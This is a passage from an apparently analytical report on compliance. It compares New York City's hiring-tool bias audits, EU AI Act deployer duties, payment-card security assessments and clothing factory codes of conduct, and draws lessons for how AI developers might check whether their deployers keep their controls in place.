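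Many of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed thought the definition was too open to interpretation, and some who knew how the city had drafted it blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers. Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Some employers would then have to audit tools their recruiters barely use, but a regulator could tell whether the law applied by examining the software, without reconstructing how recruiters made their decisions.

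### Auditors, employers and vendors

Employers are legally required to commission an audit, but vendors often hold the data that auditors need. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that getting vendors to cooperate was among the biggest obstacles to complying. Others said confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers had blocked access. An employer that wanted a thorough audit could therefore fail to get one.

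Some audits used very poor data. One employer that had not recorded its applicants' gender assumed that half were women, because about half the national population is. Auditors also described guessing applicants' race or gender from their names, which the city's rules forbid. For their early audits, some employers used another of their own departments, which they considered independent. Readers of the published summaries might not notice any of this.

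Even an honest audit could be incomplete. The rules let auditors omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data, because results for so few people are unreliable. Wright and colleagues found that the published audits omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups.

The city does not require vendors to audit their products, but its guidance says that they may. Vendors have a commercial reason to do so, since an audit can reassure customers. The rules let an employer use an audit based on several customers' combined data if it contributed its own data. Some employers in Wright and colleagues' sample had posted the same report as their vendor, so the 18 employers had only 13 different reports.

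Combining data from several employers can help a small employer with too few applicants for a meaningful result, but it can also hide bias at one of them. A tool that treats men and women equally across forty customers may still treat them unequally at one, for example because that employer recruits engineers while the others mostly recruit sales staff.

An earlier version of *Auditing Work* concluded that employers whose tools the law should cover had complied too little, while vendors, who had no duty to audit, had done more than it required. If so, the law may have encouraged some useful testing by companies it does not bind. But a vendor's audit cannot show whether an employer's recruiters use the tool properly.

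The audits seem to have changed how some employers behave. One auditor said that the law had led clients to think about responsible uses of AI. Another reported that having a document about the software showed staff that it was appropriate for them to have a say in how their company used AI. Staff who believe this may be more willing to report a fault. However, both auditors sell services to these employers, and neither account is evidence that anyone reported a fault.

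### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law over its first two years. The city department had examined audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

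The 17 violations were only potential, and one company may have had several, so fewer than 17 of the 32 companies may have broken the law. But the companies came from lists of employers with published audits, so they had made some visible effort to comply. If even these companies had this many possible violations, a posted audit is weak evidence that an employer met the law's requirements, let alone that its tool is fair.

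DLA Piper reports that the department reviewed the 32 companies without using its workbook for investigating violations or consulting the technical specialists available to it elsewhere in city government. This is decoupling by the regulator, which did not follow its own procedure for checking employers' compliance.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. When state auditors tested the city's telephone hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants have little reason to complain if they don't know that software rejected them. Although the department had done little to look for non-compliance, it told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence that the problem was widespread.

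The department did not routinely check whether employers had renewed their audits or record the dates of the old ones, which is the most serious finding about maintenance. An employer that posted an audit in 2023 and never commissioned another could easily have escaped notice, so the yearly requirement may have worked more like a requirement to do one audit.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to consult the technical specialists, use interviews and demonstrations of the tools, and monitor whether employers renew their audits. Checking renewals would be a scheduled assessment, like the ones card companies require of merchants. A demonstration might reveal more, especially if the department watched a recruiter use the tool on real applications.

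However, the department cited limited resources and refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the 17 that the state auditors had identified. Wright and colleagues had thought the law did not let the department investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's office concluded that it does. As long as the department waits for complaints, an employer that has wrongly decided it is exempt faces little risk of enforcement.

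In 2026 the city also ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, under *Local Law 25 of 2026*. If the study counts the employers using such tools, it would help researchers estimate how many audits are missing. In Illinois, by contrast, amendments that took effect in January 2026 prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require notice, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). An employer there cannot comply with the prohibition merely by publishing an unfavourable audit result.

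### What the EU AI Act will require of deployers

The EU AI Act will give European employers continuing duties when they use high-risk AI, including software for recruiting and selecting staff. The Act classifies such software largely by its intended use, so employers should find it harder to exempt themselves by claiming that they give the software's score little weight.

Deployers do not have to meet these duties yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery. So there is no record of compliance to examine, but the duties themselves give some idea of which ones deployers could meet by producing a document.

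Article 26 contains most of the duties. The table uses Teichmann's summary of them, and the other two columns give examples of how an employer might respond.

| Duty under Article 26 | What a document could show | What maintenance would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions | A policy telling staff to follow them | Comparing the instructions with what staff do, and repeating this when the provider revises them |
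| Ensure human oversight and train staff | A named reviewer with a training certificate | Planting an obviously wrong score to see whether the reviewer notices |
| Monitor the system's performance | A monitoring plan | Examining results regularly and investigating changes |
| Keep automatic logs for at least six months | A policy on storing records | Confirming that the logs are complete, and reading some of them |
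| Suspend use if the system poses a risk | A procedure for switching it off | Noticing the risk and switching it off |

Monitoring comes closest to active maintenance because an employer has to keep doing it as the tool and the applicants change. The duty to suspend a dangerous system depends on monitoring, since an employer that never examines the system's results will rarely find a reason to suspend it. But an employer could also produce a monthly report that nobody reads, so the value of monitoring will depend largely on whether regulators ask for the report or for evidence of what the employer did after receiving it.

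Human oversight is the easiest duty to satisfy on paper. Like the developers' usage policies that require human review, it calls for a competent person, and it is much easier to check that someone has been appointed than that they review decisions attentively. An employer could appoint a well-trained recruiter and then give her 400 rejections to approve in a morning, leaving her little time to consider each one.

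Logs may be the most useful evidence for an inspector. Six months of them are harder to fake convincingly than a policy, which an employer can write the day before a visit. They could show whether the reviewer ever disagreed with the tool, or whether scores shifted after an update. However, an employer that keeps logs for only the minimum period will have deleted half the year's records by the time a yearly inspector arrives.

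## Card companies' security rules for merchants

Businesses that take payment cards have faced regular security checks since the 2000s. Card companies set the rules and bind merchants to them by contract, much as an AI developer's usage policy binds its customers, so merchants are the closest older parallel to AI deployers. Unlike any of the AI cases, the card industry also has many years of results from checks made before the yearly one. In most of those years, fewer than half of the organisations checked had every required control in place, although nearly all had passed an earlier assessment.

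### How the rules reach a merchant

Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB formed the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council to set common rules for everyone who handles card data. Its main product, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), has twelve requirements. Merchants must (1) run firewalls and similar network controls, (2) configure their systems securely, (3) protect stored card data and (4) encrypt it when sending it over public networks. They must (5) guard against malicious software, (6) keep their own software secure and patched, (7) give access only to staff who need it, (8) identify every user and (9) restrict physical access to the data. They must also (10) log who uses the data, (11) test their security regularly and (12) maintain security policies and programmes.

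*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) explains that the standard reaches merchants through their banks. Each merchant has an acquirer, the bank that receives card payments on its behalf. The acquirer asks for proof of compliance before opening or keeping the merchant's account, and the card companies ask the acquirer for proof of its own compliance.

How merchants prove they follow the rules depends on their size. Merchants with more than six million card transactions a year need an on-site audit by an outside assessor, and those with between one and six million may need one. Smaller merchants assess their own compliance in a questionnaire. Merchants of every size also need an outside company to scan their systems over the internet every quarter. Most online merchants are small, so their banks rely on the questionnaire and the scans.

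Merchants' answers to the questionnaire mostly have to be taken on trust. Rahaman and colleagues found that a scanner could check the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the longest version for merchants. Most of the others concern company policies or how a firm's software works, which nobody can see from outside.

Card companies mostly penalise merchants after something has gone wrong. They may fine a merchant if criminals steal card data because the merchant did not comply. American federal law does not require compliance. Some states' laws do, but Rahaman and colleagues found no mention in those laws of legal consequences for answering the questionnaire untruthfully. The council says it is not involved in enforcement (PCI Security Standards Council, *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report*, 2018). A merchant that answers falsely may therefore pay nothing if it never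 suffers a theft. Similarly, Microsoft's customers need to prove that they used its safeguards only if somebody sues them.

The standard lets an organisation with a legitimate technical or business reason for not meeting a requirement as written use a substitute, called a compensating control. About a quarter of the organisations in the studies below used at least one in most recent years, and the studies count those organisations as compliant.

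### A check before the yearly check

Most of the figures on maintenance come from Verizon, an American telecoms company that also assesses other firms' compliance. Assessors from Verizon and five other companies contribute interim reports, which Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* describes as snapshots of an organisation's controls before its final yearly assessment. Verizon calls an organisation fully compliant if the assessor finds every applicable control in place.

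According to Verizon's *The state of PCI DSS compliance* (2022), nearly all of the organisations had passed a previous assessment. A control missing at the interim check has therefore probably lapsed since then, though the earlier assessor may have overlooked the fault, or the organisation may have added a system that it has not yet secured.

Verizon's explanation is that many organisations attend to their controls only towards the end of the yearly cycle. In *Majority of Organizations Fail to Maintain Payment Card Security Standards* (2014), a Verizon manager complained that these organisations treated compliance as "a single annual event". The invented chatbot firm that hired an agency nurse for the week of its December visit treated compliance the same way.

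An organisation knows in advance about an interim check, so it can prepare, and some controls that the assessor finds in place may have been missing a month earlier. It may also treat the check as a rehearsal and leave known faults for later, which would make it look more careless than it is. InternetNews' *Initial PCI Compliance Only 11 Percent* quotes the head of Verizon's card-security practice describing one year's result as compliance "during the first assessment", which sounds more like the opening stage of a yearly review than an independent visit halfway through the year. The interim figures therefore show how many organisations were ready before an assessor had told them what to fix, but they are weaker evidence of how long the faults had lasted.

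### From 11% to 55%, and down to 14%

The share of organisations that were fully compliant at the interim check rose quickly at first, from 7.5% in 2012 to 11.1% in 2013 and 20.0% in 2014 (Verizon, 2015). The later figures below come from the 2024 report. The last column gives the control gap, the average share of required controls that assessors found missing.

| Year | Fully compliant at interim check | Controls missing |
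|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Some of these numbers have changed between editions. Kerner (2018), in *PCI-DSS Compliance Declining, Verizon Reports*, gave the original figure for 2017 as 52.5%, which is only trivially different from the later one. Verizon's *2016 Payment Security Report* (2016) put the figure for 2015 at 37.1%, more than eleven points below the later one, so the rise from 2014 to 2015 may have been much smaller than the current series suggests.

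The mix of organisations also changes from year to year. In 2020, full compliance rose by 15.5 points to 43.4%, which Verizon attributes mainly to a larger share of data from the Asia-Pacific region, where 85% of organisations were fully compliant. That region supplied 23% of the data, up from 9.3% the year before. If its share had stayed at 9.3%, the worldwide figure would have been about 36%, so the change in the mix accounts for roughly half of the rise. The rest seems to reflect real improvement, since compliance also rose in Europe and the Americas.

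The low figure for 2023 is based on few organisations. Digital Commerce 360's *nearly 90 companies fall short protecting payment data* (2014) reported that Verizon's assessors had examined more than 500 companies over three years, but the totals in the 2024 report imply only about 65 assessments for 2023 and 35 for 2022. If so, the 14.3% for 2023 is about nine organisations, and sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere between about 8% and 25%. Verizon suggests that many organisations were also busy preparing for a new version of the standard. Full compliance probably fell, but it is uncertain by how much.

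### Why the headline figure can mislead

An organisation that misses one control out of hundreds counts as a failure, just like one that has stopped maintaining any. If each organisation had a 90% chance of maintaining each of the twelve requirements, and a lapse in one didn't affect the others, only about 28% of organisations (0.9¹²) would be fully compliant, which is almost exactly Verizon's figure for 2019.

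Actual results for individual requirements were worse than in this example. In 2023, the share of organisations that had a requirement fully in place ranged from 90.5% for encrypting card data in transit to 47.6% for regular testing, and averaged about 69%. That year, 14.3% of organisations had all twelve requirements in place, compared with the roughly 1% expected if lapses were independent. Lapses must therefore be concentrated in some organisations, which miss several requirements at once.

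Clustering suggests that something about the organisation itself matters, such as its money, staff or managers' interest in security. The differences between industries suggest that expertise matters. In 2017, 77.8% of IT services companies were fully compliant, compared with 56.3% of retailers and 38.5% of hospitality businesses, according to Kerner. A hotel may care about its guests' card numbers but employ nobody who can read a firewall log, just as some hospitals have nobody who can test a sepsis model.

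In 2023, assessors found that organisations lacked only 4.5% of required controls on average. This control gap had fallen from 6.8% in 2015, even though the share of organisations in full compliance fell from 48.4% to 14.3% over the same period. Whether this is better for cardholders depends on which controls were missing, because an attacker may need only one gap.

The percentages don't transfer to AI deployers, who usually have far fewer controls to maintain. If each of the invented chatbot firm's three controls had a 90% chance of still working after a year, all three would work in 73% of such firms. A developer that used Verizon's all-or-nothing count would therefore get a much higher figure for its customers than Verizon gets for merchants, even if the customers were no more careful.

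Verizon has a commercial interest in alarming figures because it has sold card-security consulting and assessments since 2002. Its summary of the 2024 findings, *Protect payment card data and your business* (2024), invites readers to contact its representatives for help. But Verizon also publishes the small control gap beside the alarming headline, and it states that its data may not represent organisations in general.

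A larger problem is that the data leave out small merchants that only fill in the questionnaire, because every organisation included had an outside assessor. Those merchants may be worse at maintaining controls because they have less expertise, or better because they have simpler systems. They are also more like the small firms that build chatbots on a developer's model than the assessed organisations are.

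### Regular testing lapses most often

In every year from 2014 to 2023, fewer organisations fully complied with Requirement 11, which covers regular security testing, than with any other requirement in the standard. It requires organisations to scan their networks for known weaknesses, hire or train people to attempt break-ins, and watch for intruders and unexpected changes to files. Of the tasks in the standard, these are the closest to active maintenance, because organisations use them to find out whether their other controls have stopped working.

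Organisations kept their written procedures in place much better than they kept up the work those procedures describe. The figures below are for 2023, and the last column lists tasks that staff have to repeat or keep up to date.

| Subject | Written procedures in place | Continuing task in place |
|---|---|---|
| Secure configuration | 96.9% | Keeping an inventory of systems: 72.3% |
| Malicious software | 98.5% | Maintaining antivirus software: 84.6% |
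| Secure software | 96.9% | Protecting software from known weaknesses: 75.4% |
| Access logs | 98.5% | Keeping logs for a year: 84.6% |
| Security testing | 96.9% | Scanning networks for weaknesses: 61.5% |

Some continuing tasks did not lapse, such as testing for unauthorised wireless access points, which was in place at 96.9% of organisations. But the general pattern is what one would expect if written procedures last longer than the work they describe. For example, a procedure for quarterly scans can stay on the server after the person who ran them has left.

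Organisations often miss the network scans because they leave them too late. Security Management's *Payment Problems*, which summarises Verizon's findings for 2019, reports that some wait until the month before a passing scan is due. The scan may then reveal serious weaknesses that they must fix within 30 days but can't. A typical obstacle is an old server that its manufacturer no longer supports. Replacing it may take months, and an earlier scan would have left time to deal with it. Verizon also attributes missed scans to changes in staff responsibilities and a lack of oversight, so organisations can miss them without acting in bad faith.

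Compliance with Requirement 11 may also be low because missed work is hard to make up. An assessor looks for four quarterly scans in the past twelve months, and in 2023 about a fifth of organisations could not show four external ones. A company that has neglected its firewall all year can repair it the week before the assessor arrives, but it can't run a scan it missed in April. Compliance with the other requirements may therefore have lapsed more often than the figures show, because organisations had time to restore it before the assessment.

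AI developers could use the same principle by asking deployers for four test results a year, dated at least two months apart. A deployer that had forgotten about its filter since January would then have to invent records to hide this in December.

### Scanners that passed an unsafe shop

Rahaman and colleagues tested the scanning companies and then more than a thousand real shops. Their evidence does not come from a company selling compliance services.

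For the first test, the researchers built an imitation online shop called BuggyCart with 35 deliberate security faults. A scanner could in principle detect 29 of these from outside, and the rules required a merchant to fix 26 of those 29. The researchers ordered scans from six companies, four of which the council had approved. After each scan, they fixed only the faults the company insisted on and ordered another scan, until the shop passed.

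All six companies certified the shop while it still had serious faults. The best scanner found 21 of the 29 faults and left seven in the certified shop. The worst, which the council had not approved, found seven and left 25. None of the six noticed that the shop let customers log in over an unencrypted connection. All of them noticed that its database was open to the internet, but only two made the shop fix this before certifying it. Paying more did not guarantee a stricter scan, because the most expensive service, at $2,995 a year, used the same scanning technology as one that cost $495.

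A merchant could therefore pay for every quarterly scan, make every fix the scans required, and still have poor security. Verizon's figures cannot show this means–ends decoupling because they cover only whether the scans took place and what they found.

For the second test, Rahaman and colleagues checked 1,203 shopping websites for 17 of the same faults, using a tool that would not disrupt working sites. 86% of the sites had at least one fault that should have prevented certification, and 43% had two or more. The tool seems to have been accurate, as the researchers found only one false alarm when they checked its results on 100 of the sites by hand.

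Blame for the 86% is harder to assign. The most common disqualifying fault, found on 63% of sites, was loading program code from another company without checking whether anyone had tampered with it. Only one of the six scanners had flagged this on the imitation shop, so many merchants may never have heard of the problem. But 23% of the sites lacked certain protective settings that all four approved scanners had required. Those merchants may have let the settings lapse after a scan, used a laxer scanner, or never passed a scan. Rahaman and colleagues assumed that most of the sites had passed one, because the merchants' banks should have required it, but did not confirm this for individual merchants.

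Scanning companies have a weak incentive to be strict, because merchants choose and pay them, and a merchant that keeps failing may switch to another company. An employer in New York that dislikes its bias auditor could do the same. The council told Rahaman and colleagues that it keeps changing its test for scanning companies so that they cannot learn the answers, and that it warns or removes companies after feedback from customers. Changing the test seems more promising than relying on feedback, because a merchant has little reason to complain about a scanning company that lets it pass.

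If AI developers start to rely on outside testers, they could copy the BuggyCart method. A developer could build a dummy chatbot with twenty known faults, such as a filter that ignores photographs, and ask each testing company to assess it. This would cost little and show the developer which companies' certificates were trustworthy before any deployer relied on them.

### The Target breach

In 2013, criminals stole the details of 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target, which officially complied with the standard at the time. Rahaman and colleagues attribute the theft to insecure practices within Target's internal networks. Target's controls may have lapsed after its last assessment, or the assessor may have missed a fault. Target may instead have met every requirement of a standard that was too weak to prevent the theft.

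Verizon's records of other thefts seem to count against the last explanation. Verizon told Kerner in 2018 that, over 14 years, it had not confirmed a breach at any organisation that was fully compliant at the time. If that is right, the breached companies that held certificates had either stopped complying fully or should never have been certified.

But Verizon's claim shows less than it seems to. Investigators who arrive after a theft are looking for a fault, and the version of the standard in use in 2018 had more than 400 test procedures that an organisation could fail. Even in the best year Verizon recorded, nearly half of the organisations it studied fell short of the standard, and no one claimed that all of them had been breached. The claim also lets Verizon blame every breach on the merchant and none on the standard. American Banker's *More Merchants Reach PCI Compliance, But Not All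 Stay There* reports criticism that the standard encourages a "check the boxes" mentality and relies too heavily on keeping attackers out rather than detecting them.

According to Kerner, only 8.4% of breached organisations had Requirement 10, on logging and monitoring access, in place at the time of the breach. At the interim checks of 2023, 60.3% of organisations did. The figures come from different years, and investigators are probably stricter after a theft than assessors are before one, but the gap is large enough to suggest that organisations that stopped monitoring their systems were at greater risk of a breach.

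### Version 4.0 and continuous upkeep

The council has since rewritten the standard, partly to discourage organisations from preparing only for the yearly assessment. Version 4.0 replaced the previous version in March 2024, and version 4.0.1 followed with minor corrections. Organisations had until March 2025 to meet many of the new requirements.

Verizon writes that many organisations took a "fire and forget" approach under the old version of PCI DSS, installing a control without later checking whether it worked. Version 4.0 puts more emphasis on whether a control achieves its purpose and treats compliance as part of everyday business. *Solving PCI DSS v4.0 Challenges With Confidence* (2022), a conference presentation by the PCI Security Standards Council, lists stricter measurement and reporting of effectiveness among the changes. Organisations also have to show assessors more evidence.

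The new rules on scripts, the small programs that run on a web page, are difficult to meet with a once-a-year check. A shop's payment page often loads scripts from other companies for advertising, analytics or customer chat. If criminals alter one of these at its source, it can copy card numbers as customers type them, even though nobody at the shop has changed anything. Merchants must now keep an inventory of every script on their payment pages, justify each one and confirm that it is authorised, according to *The Verizon 2024 Payment Security Report* (PCI Security Standards Council, 2024). They must also monitor the scripts for changes.

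An equivalent rule for AI deployers would require them to record when the model behind each product changed and when they next tested its controls. An assessor could then compare the dates.

A merchant could still appear to meet the script rule without assessing each script. Source Defense, a company that sells script protection, counted more than 18 scripts per page on large merchants' websites. An employee who has to justify that many could easily copy the same sentence into every row of the inventory, much as the dispatch manager approved the chatbot's drafts. The monitoring is harder to fake, provided somebody investigates the alerts.

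In its 2024 report, whose data end in 2023, Verizon considered it "too early to tell" whether version 4.0 would make organisations better at keeping controls in place. The share of fully compliant organisations will be a poor measure of the new version's effect, because the added requirements could lower that share even if merchants maintained their old controls better than before. It would be more useful to compare tasks that both versions require, for example by checking whether more organisations can produce all four quarterly scans.

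## Factories under buyers' codes of conduct

Clothing brands impose codes of conduct on the factories that supply them, much as card companies set rules for merchants. Card companies mostly penalise merchants after something has gone wrong, but some brands have also sent staff to help factories comply. Researchers have used records from Nike and Gap to study whether help or threats work better. At Gap, extra help for failing factories had no detectable effect on their next audit until the company also threatened to stop buying from them. At Nike's suppliers, compliance on pay and working hours improved after factories adopted a new production method, but compliance on health and safety did not.

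Like an AI deployer, a factory is subject to rules set by a larger company that can end the relationship. But Gap pays its suppliers, so a factory that loses Gap's orders loses income. A deployer pays the developer, and if it loses its account it has to find another model, which may be easy. Threats from clothing brands may therefore work better than similar threats from AI developers.

### What a factory audit covers

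Gap buys clothes from factories in countries such as China, India and Vietnam, where governments often enforce labour law weakly. Campaigners pressed brands to improve conditions in such factories, and the brands responded with codes of conduct. Amengual and Distelhorst (2020), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards*, cite a 2008 survey in which more than 90% of the world's 250 largest companies had codes for their suppliers. They argue that companies adopted these codes to keep their legitimacy. Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict decoupling here, because a code can satisfy campaigners even if the factories ignore it.

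Gap's code limits overtime and covers employment contracts and safety, among other things. Auditors, most of them Gap's own staff, visit each factory once a year for one or two days. They inspect the building, compare contracts and payroll records with the legal standards, and interview managers and between 5 and 50 workers. They can record more than 700 kinds of violation. The most common are minor safety problems, such as faults with exit routes, which auditors found in 43% of audits. They found serious overtime violations in 15% and verbal abuse, which Gap puts in its most serious category, in 4%.

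A computer at the office then deducts points for each violation, and more for severe or repeated ones. A factory that scores below a fixed threshold fails. Every factory, whatever its grade, receives a plan that lists each violation with the steps and deadlines for correcting it, and Gap's staff help the factory carry out the plan.

A single score can hide how serious a factory's violations are. If a minor violation lowered the score by one point and a grave one by ten, a factory with ten trivial safety faults would get the same score as one whose supervisors abused the workers. Auditors also struggle to detect some violations, such as interference with workers' right to join a union.

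### Two Mexican factories with similar scores

In an early large-scale study of codes of conduct, *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?*, Richard Locke, Fei Qin and Alberto Brause analysed audits of 800 Nike suppliers in 51 countries from 1998 to 2005. Working conditions varied with a factory's country, including how capable that country's labour inspectors were, according to a note in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Improving Work Conditions in a Global Supply Chain*. A factory's good score may therefore be partly due to government inspectors, and Nike could easily give its own code too much credit.

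*Beyond Corporate Codes of Conduct* (Locke and Romis, 2006) compares two Mexican factories that made T-shirts for Nike and other companies. Both had unionised workers and seemed to recruit, train and pay them in similar ways, and Nike's auditors had given them comparable scores. But when Locke and Romis studied the factories on site, they found significant differences in working conditions. Because both factories were in Mexico, differences between countries can't explain this. Locke and Romis traced it to how each factory organised its work and managed its staff, which the code and the audits had done little to change.

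*Beyond corporate codes of conduct* (Locke, Kochan and colleagues, 2007) combines the case studies with the results from the 800 suppliers and discusses how codes fit with other ways of improving working conditions. The case studies are useful mainly as a warning that two factories can get the same score and treat their workers differently. Two factories are too few to show how often this happens.

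An audit of AI deployers could have the same weakness if it recorded that a company had a reviewer but not how many cases she had to approve each hour.

### The argument for commitment

Locke told MIT News that he had originally expected the usual approach, auditing factories and threatening those that failed, to work if companies designed or funded it better. By 2009, his research had persuaded him that "just checking on factories and threatening them doesn't work".

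In *Virtue out of Necessity?*, which draws on a detailed study of a large clothing company and its suppliers, Locke, Amengual and Mangla (2009) wrote that codes and audits had brought only modest and uneven improvements in most supply chains. They attributed this to mistaken assumptions behind the approach. They argued that brands have less power over suppliers than it assumes, and that information from audits does not change people's behaviour as intended.

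Locke, Amengual and Mangla recommended what they called a commitment approach, in which the brand and the factory solve problems together, exchange information and spread practices that have worked elsewhere. They claimed that this approach already existed in many factories and had led to lasting improvements there. Harvard Business School's *Virtue Out of Necessity?*, a summary for managers, also recommends looking for the root causes of violations.

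Overtime shows why it might help to look for the cause of a violation. Suppose an auditor finds that a factory's staff work 75 hours a week, and the brand orders the factory to cut their hours or lose its contract. If the cloth arrived late and the shirts must ship on Friday, the manager may keep everyone at work and falsify the time sheets. Someone who asked why the hours were so long might discover that the brand had changed the design at the last minute, a cause that threatening the factory would not remove. Amengual and Distelhorst report that Nike found its own purchasing practices were leading factories to break its overtime limits.

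AI developers can also cause their customers' failures, for example by retiring the model a deployer tested its system prompt on. Early notice and a set of test questions would help that deployer more than a reminder that the developer can suspend its account.

The commitment approach, however, assumes that factories mostly fail to comply because they don't know how or because something prevents them. Some may know how but have decided that compliance would cost more than it is worth. Showing such a factory how to reorganise its shifts will not help if its managers prefer to use overtime. The evidence for the approach is also uncertain, because factories that cooperate with a brand may have better managers to begin with and might have improved without joint problem-solving.

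### Lean production at Nike's suppliers

Nike later provided a larger test of whether help improves working conditions. In the mid-2000s it began encouraging its clothing suppliers to adopt lean manufacturing. This method emphasises efficiency and responsiveness to raise quality, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How to Improve Working Conditions in the Developing World*. Nike wanted better productivity and quality, so any improvement in working conditions was a side effect.

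Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke (2017), in *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?*, studied more than 300 factories in 11 developing countries. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at factories that adopted lean manufacturing with the change at other factories over the same period. For example, if violations fell by 20 points at adopters and 5 points elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 15 points. Subtracting the change elsewhere removes trends that affect all factories, such as stricter national laws.

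Distelhorst and colleagues estimated that the programme reduced non-compliance with standards mainly concerning wages and working hours by 15 percentage points. This is a large effect for a programme aimed at something else, but they found no effect on health and safety.

One plausible explanation is that lean production gives factories a commercial reason to treat workers better in some ways but not others. A factory that relies on its sewing operators to notice faults and keep work flowing loses more when an experienced operator leaves over unpaid overtime, but keeping fire exits clear does not improve the quality of its clothes. If this is right, help is most likely to last where the control also benefits the business. An AI deployer has its own reasons to maintain a filter that stops its chatbot from insulting customers, but it may see human review of rejected insurance claims as only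 an expense.

The method allows for permanent differences between adopters and other factories, but not for adopters that were about to improve anyway, perhaps because a new owner was modernising everything. Nike was also still an important customer while it offered this help, so factories may have taken its suggestions more seriously than the same advice from a charity.

### Gap adds a threat

Gap changed its approach in 2016, which let Amengual and Distelhorst compare help alone with help backed by a threat. Their records from 2010 to 2019 covered successive audits at 1,366 factories in 33 countries.

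Before the change, Gap's staff contacted failing factories more often, taught them to deal with the causes of violations and followed up on the agreed repairs. Gap rarely ended a contract over labour conditions, and from 2010 to 2015 factories that failed were about as likely to lose Gap's business as those that passed.

New managers at Gap then decided that help was not enough. Campaigners had increased the pressure on clothing companies after the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than a thousand people. From mid-2016, Gap told failing factories to pass their next audits or risk losing its business. The help continued, but the managers who placed Gap's orders joined the meetings. Gap usually gave a factory a second chance after one failure, but it carried out the threat often enough to make it credible. It dropped many more failing factories in 2017 and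 2018 than before, especially those that had failed twice in a row.

To estimate the effect of failing an audit, Amengual and Distelhorst compared factories that scored just below the pass mark with those that scored just above it. Such factories are probably much alike, and the difference in their scores may be due to something as minor as a box left in front of an emergency exit that morning. But only the lower-scoring factories get a failing grade and face its consequences, so if they do better than the others at the next audit, the failing grade is probably the reason. This method, known as regression discontinuity, would not work if factories could aim for a score just above the pass mark. That would have been difficult, since even the auditors did not know the score until they returned to the office, and the researchers found no unusual cluster of scores just above the mark.

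| Period | Consequences of failing | Effect on next audit score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | Extra help | −1.2 points | −4.0 to 1.6 |
| 2015 to mid-2016 | Extra help | −2.2 points | −19.6 to 15.1 |
| Mid-2016 to 2019 | Extra help and a threat to end the contract | +11.6 points | 2.8 to 20.4 |

The 11.6-point improvement made a failing factory 22 percentage points more likely to pass its next audit. Raw counts under the newer scoring system show a similar increase. The share of failing factories that passed their next audit rose from 64% before Gap introduced the threat to 85% afterwards.

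The researchers also checked whether Gap's auditors had become more lenient towards factories that the company was threatening to drop. Audits by Better Work, an independent programme run by the International Labour Organization and the International Finance Corporation, supported the main result.

Gap changed its scoring system in 2015, so the precise estimate for help alone comes from the older system. Under the newer one, the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could have been as large as the later 11.6 points. The rise from 64% to 85% suggests that something changed in 2016, but by then Gap also had new managers, and senior people were paying more attention to the factories. Both changes could have contributed to the improvement even if no one had feared losing a contract.

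The early results do not show that help was useless, because every factory received a plan and some support, whether it passed or failed. The researchers compared factories that got a bad grade and extra help with similar factories that got only the usual help, and the usual help may have improved both groups.

The study also has no second score for factories that Gap dropped before their next audit. If the worst factories left first, the threat would look more effective than it was, although Gap's practice of giving second chances should have limited this. The method also applies only to factories near the pass mark. Factories that failed badly might have tried harder than the rest, or given up because they thought they could never pass.

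The most important uncertainty for judging maintenance is what happened between audits, which were a median of nearly a year apart. A factory that cleared its exits and corrected its payroll shortly before a visit would count as improved, just like one that had complied all year. From the second half of 2017, Gap returned to some failing factories after about six months. These earlier visits somewhat resemble the interim assessments of merchants, but Gap used them to decide whether a factory had recovered, so factories had a strong reason to prepare. The effect was about as large when the researchers left out factories that Gap had revisited within nine months.

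### Why help and threats seem to work together

The Gap study seems to contradict *Virtue out of Necessity?*, which Matthew Amengual also co-wrote. Greg Distelhorst worked on both the Gap study and the lean production study, which supports giving factories help. The Gap result is more credible because both researchers had earlier found evidence for cooperation and now found that it was not enough.

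The studies are easier to reconcile if few factories believed the threats that Locke found ineffective. Amengual and Distelhorst cite surveys suggesting that only a small minority of buyers use penalties such as ending contracts. A factory that has seen its neighbours fail to meet the code for years without losing an order may reasonably treat the code as a formality. Gap's threat was different because it came from the people who placed the orders, and some factories did lose their contracts.

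AI developers also need to consider whether deployers believe their threats to suspend them. Usage policies allow developers to suspend customers, but OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy is one of few in which the customer's name became public, and a deployer that has never heard of a suspension has little reason to expect one.

Suppliers with more to lose seem to have responded more strongly. Those with long relationships with Gap and those in highly competitive markets improved most, according to the Rotman School of Management, where Distelhorst teaches. The longer-term suppliers improved more only after the threats began, which suggests that they valued Gap's business as well as the trust that advocates of cooperation had expected to matter. An AI deployer that has built its whole product around one developer's model might be similarly responsive, while one that can switch models quickly probably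 would not.

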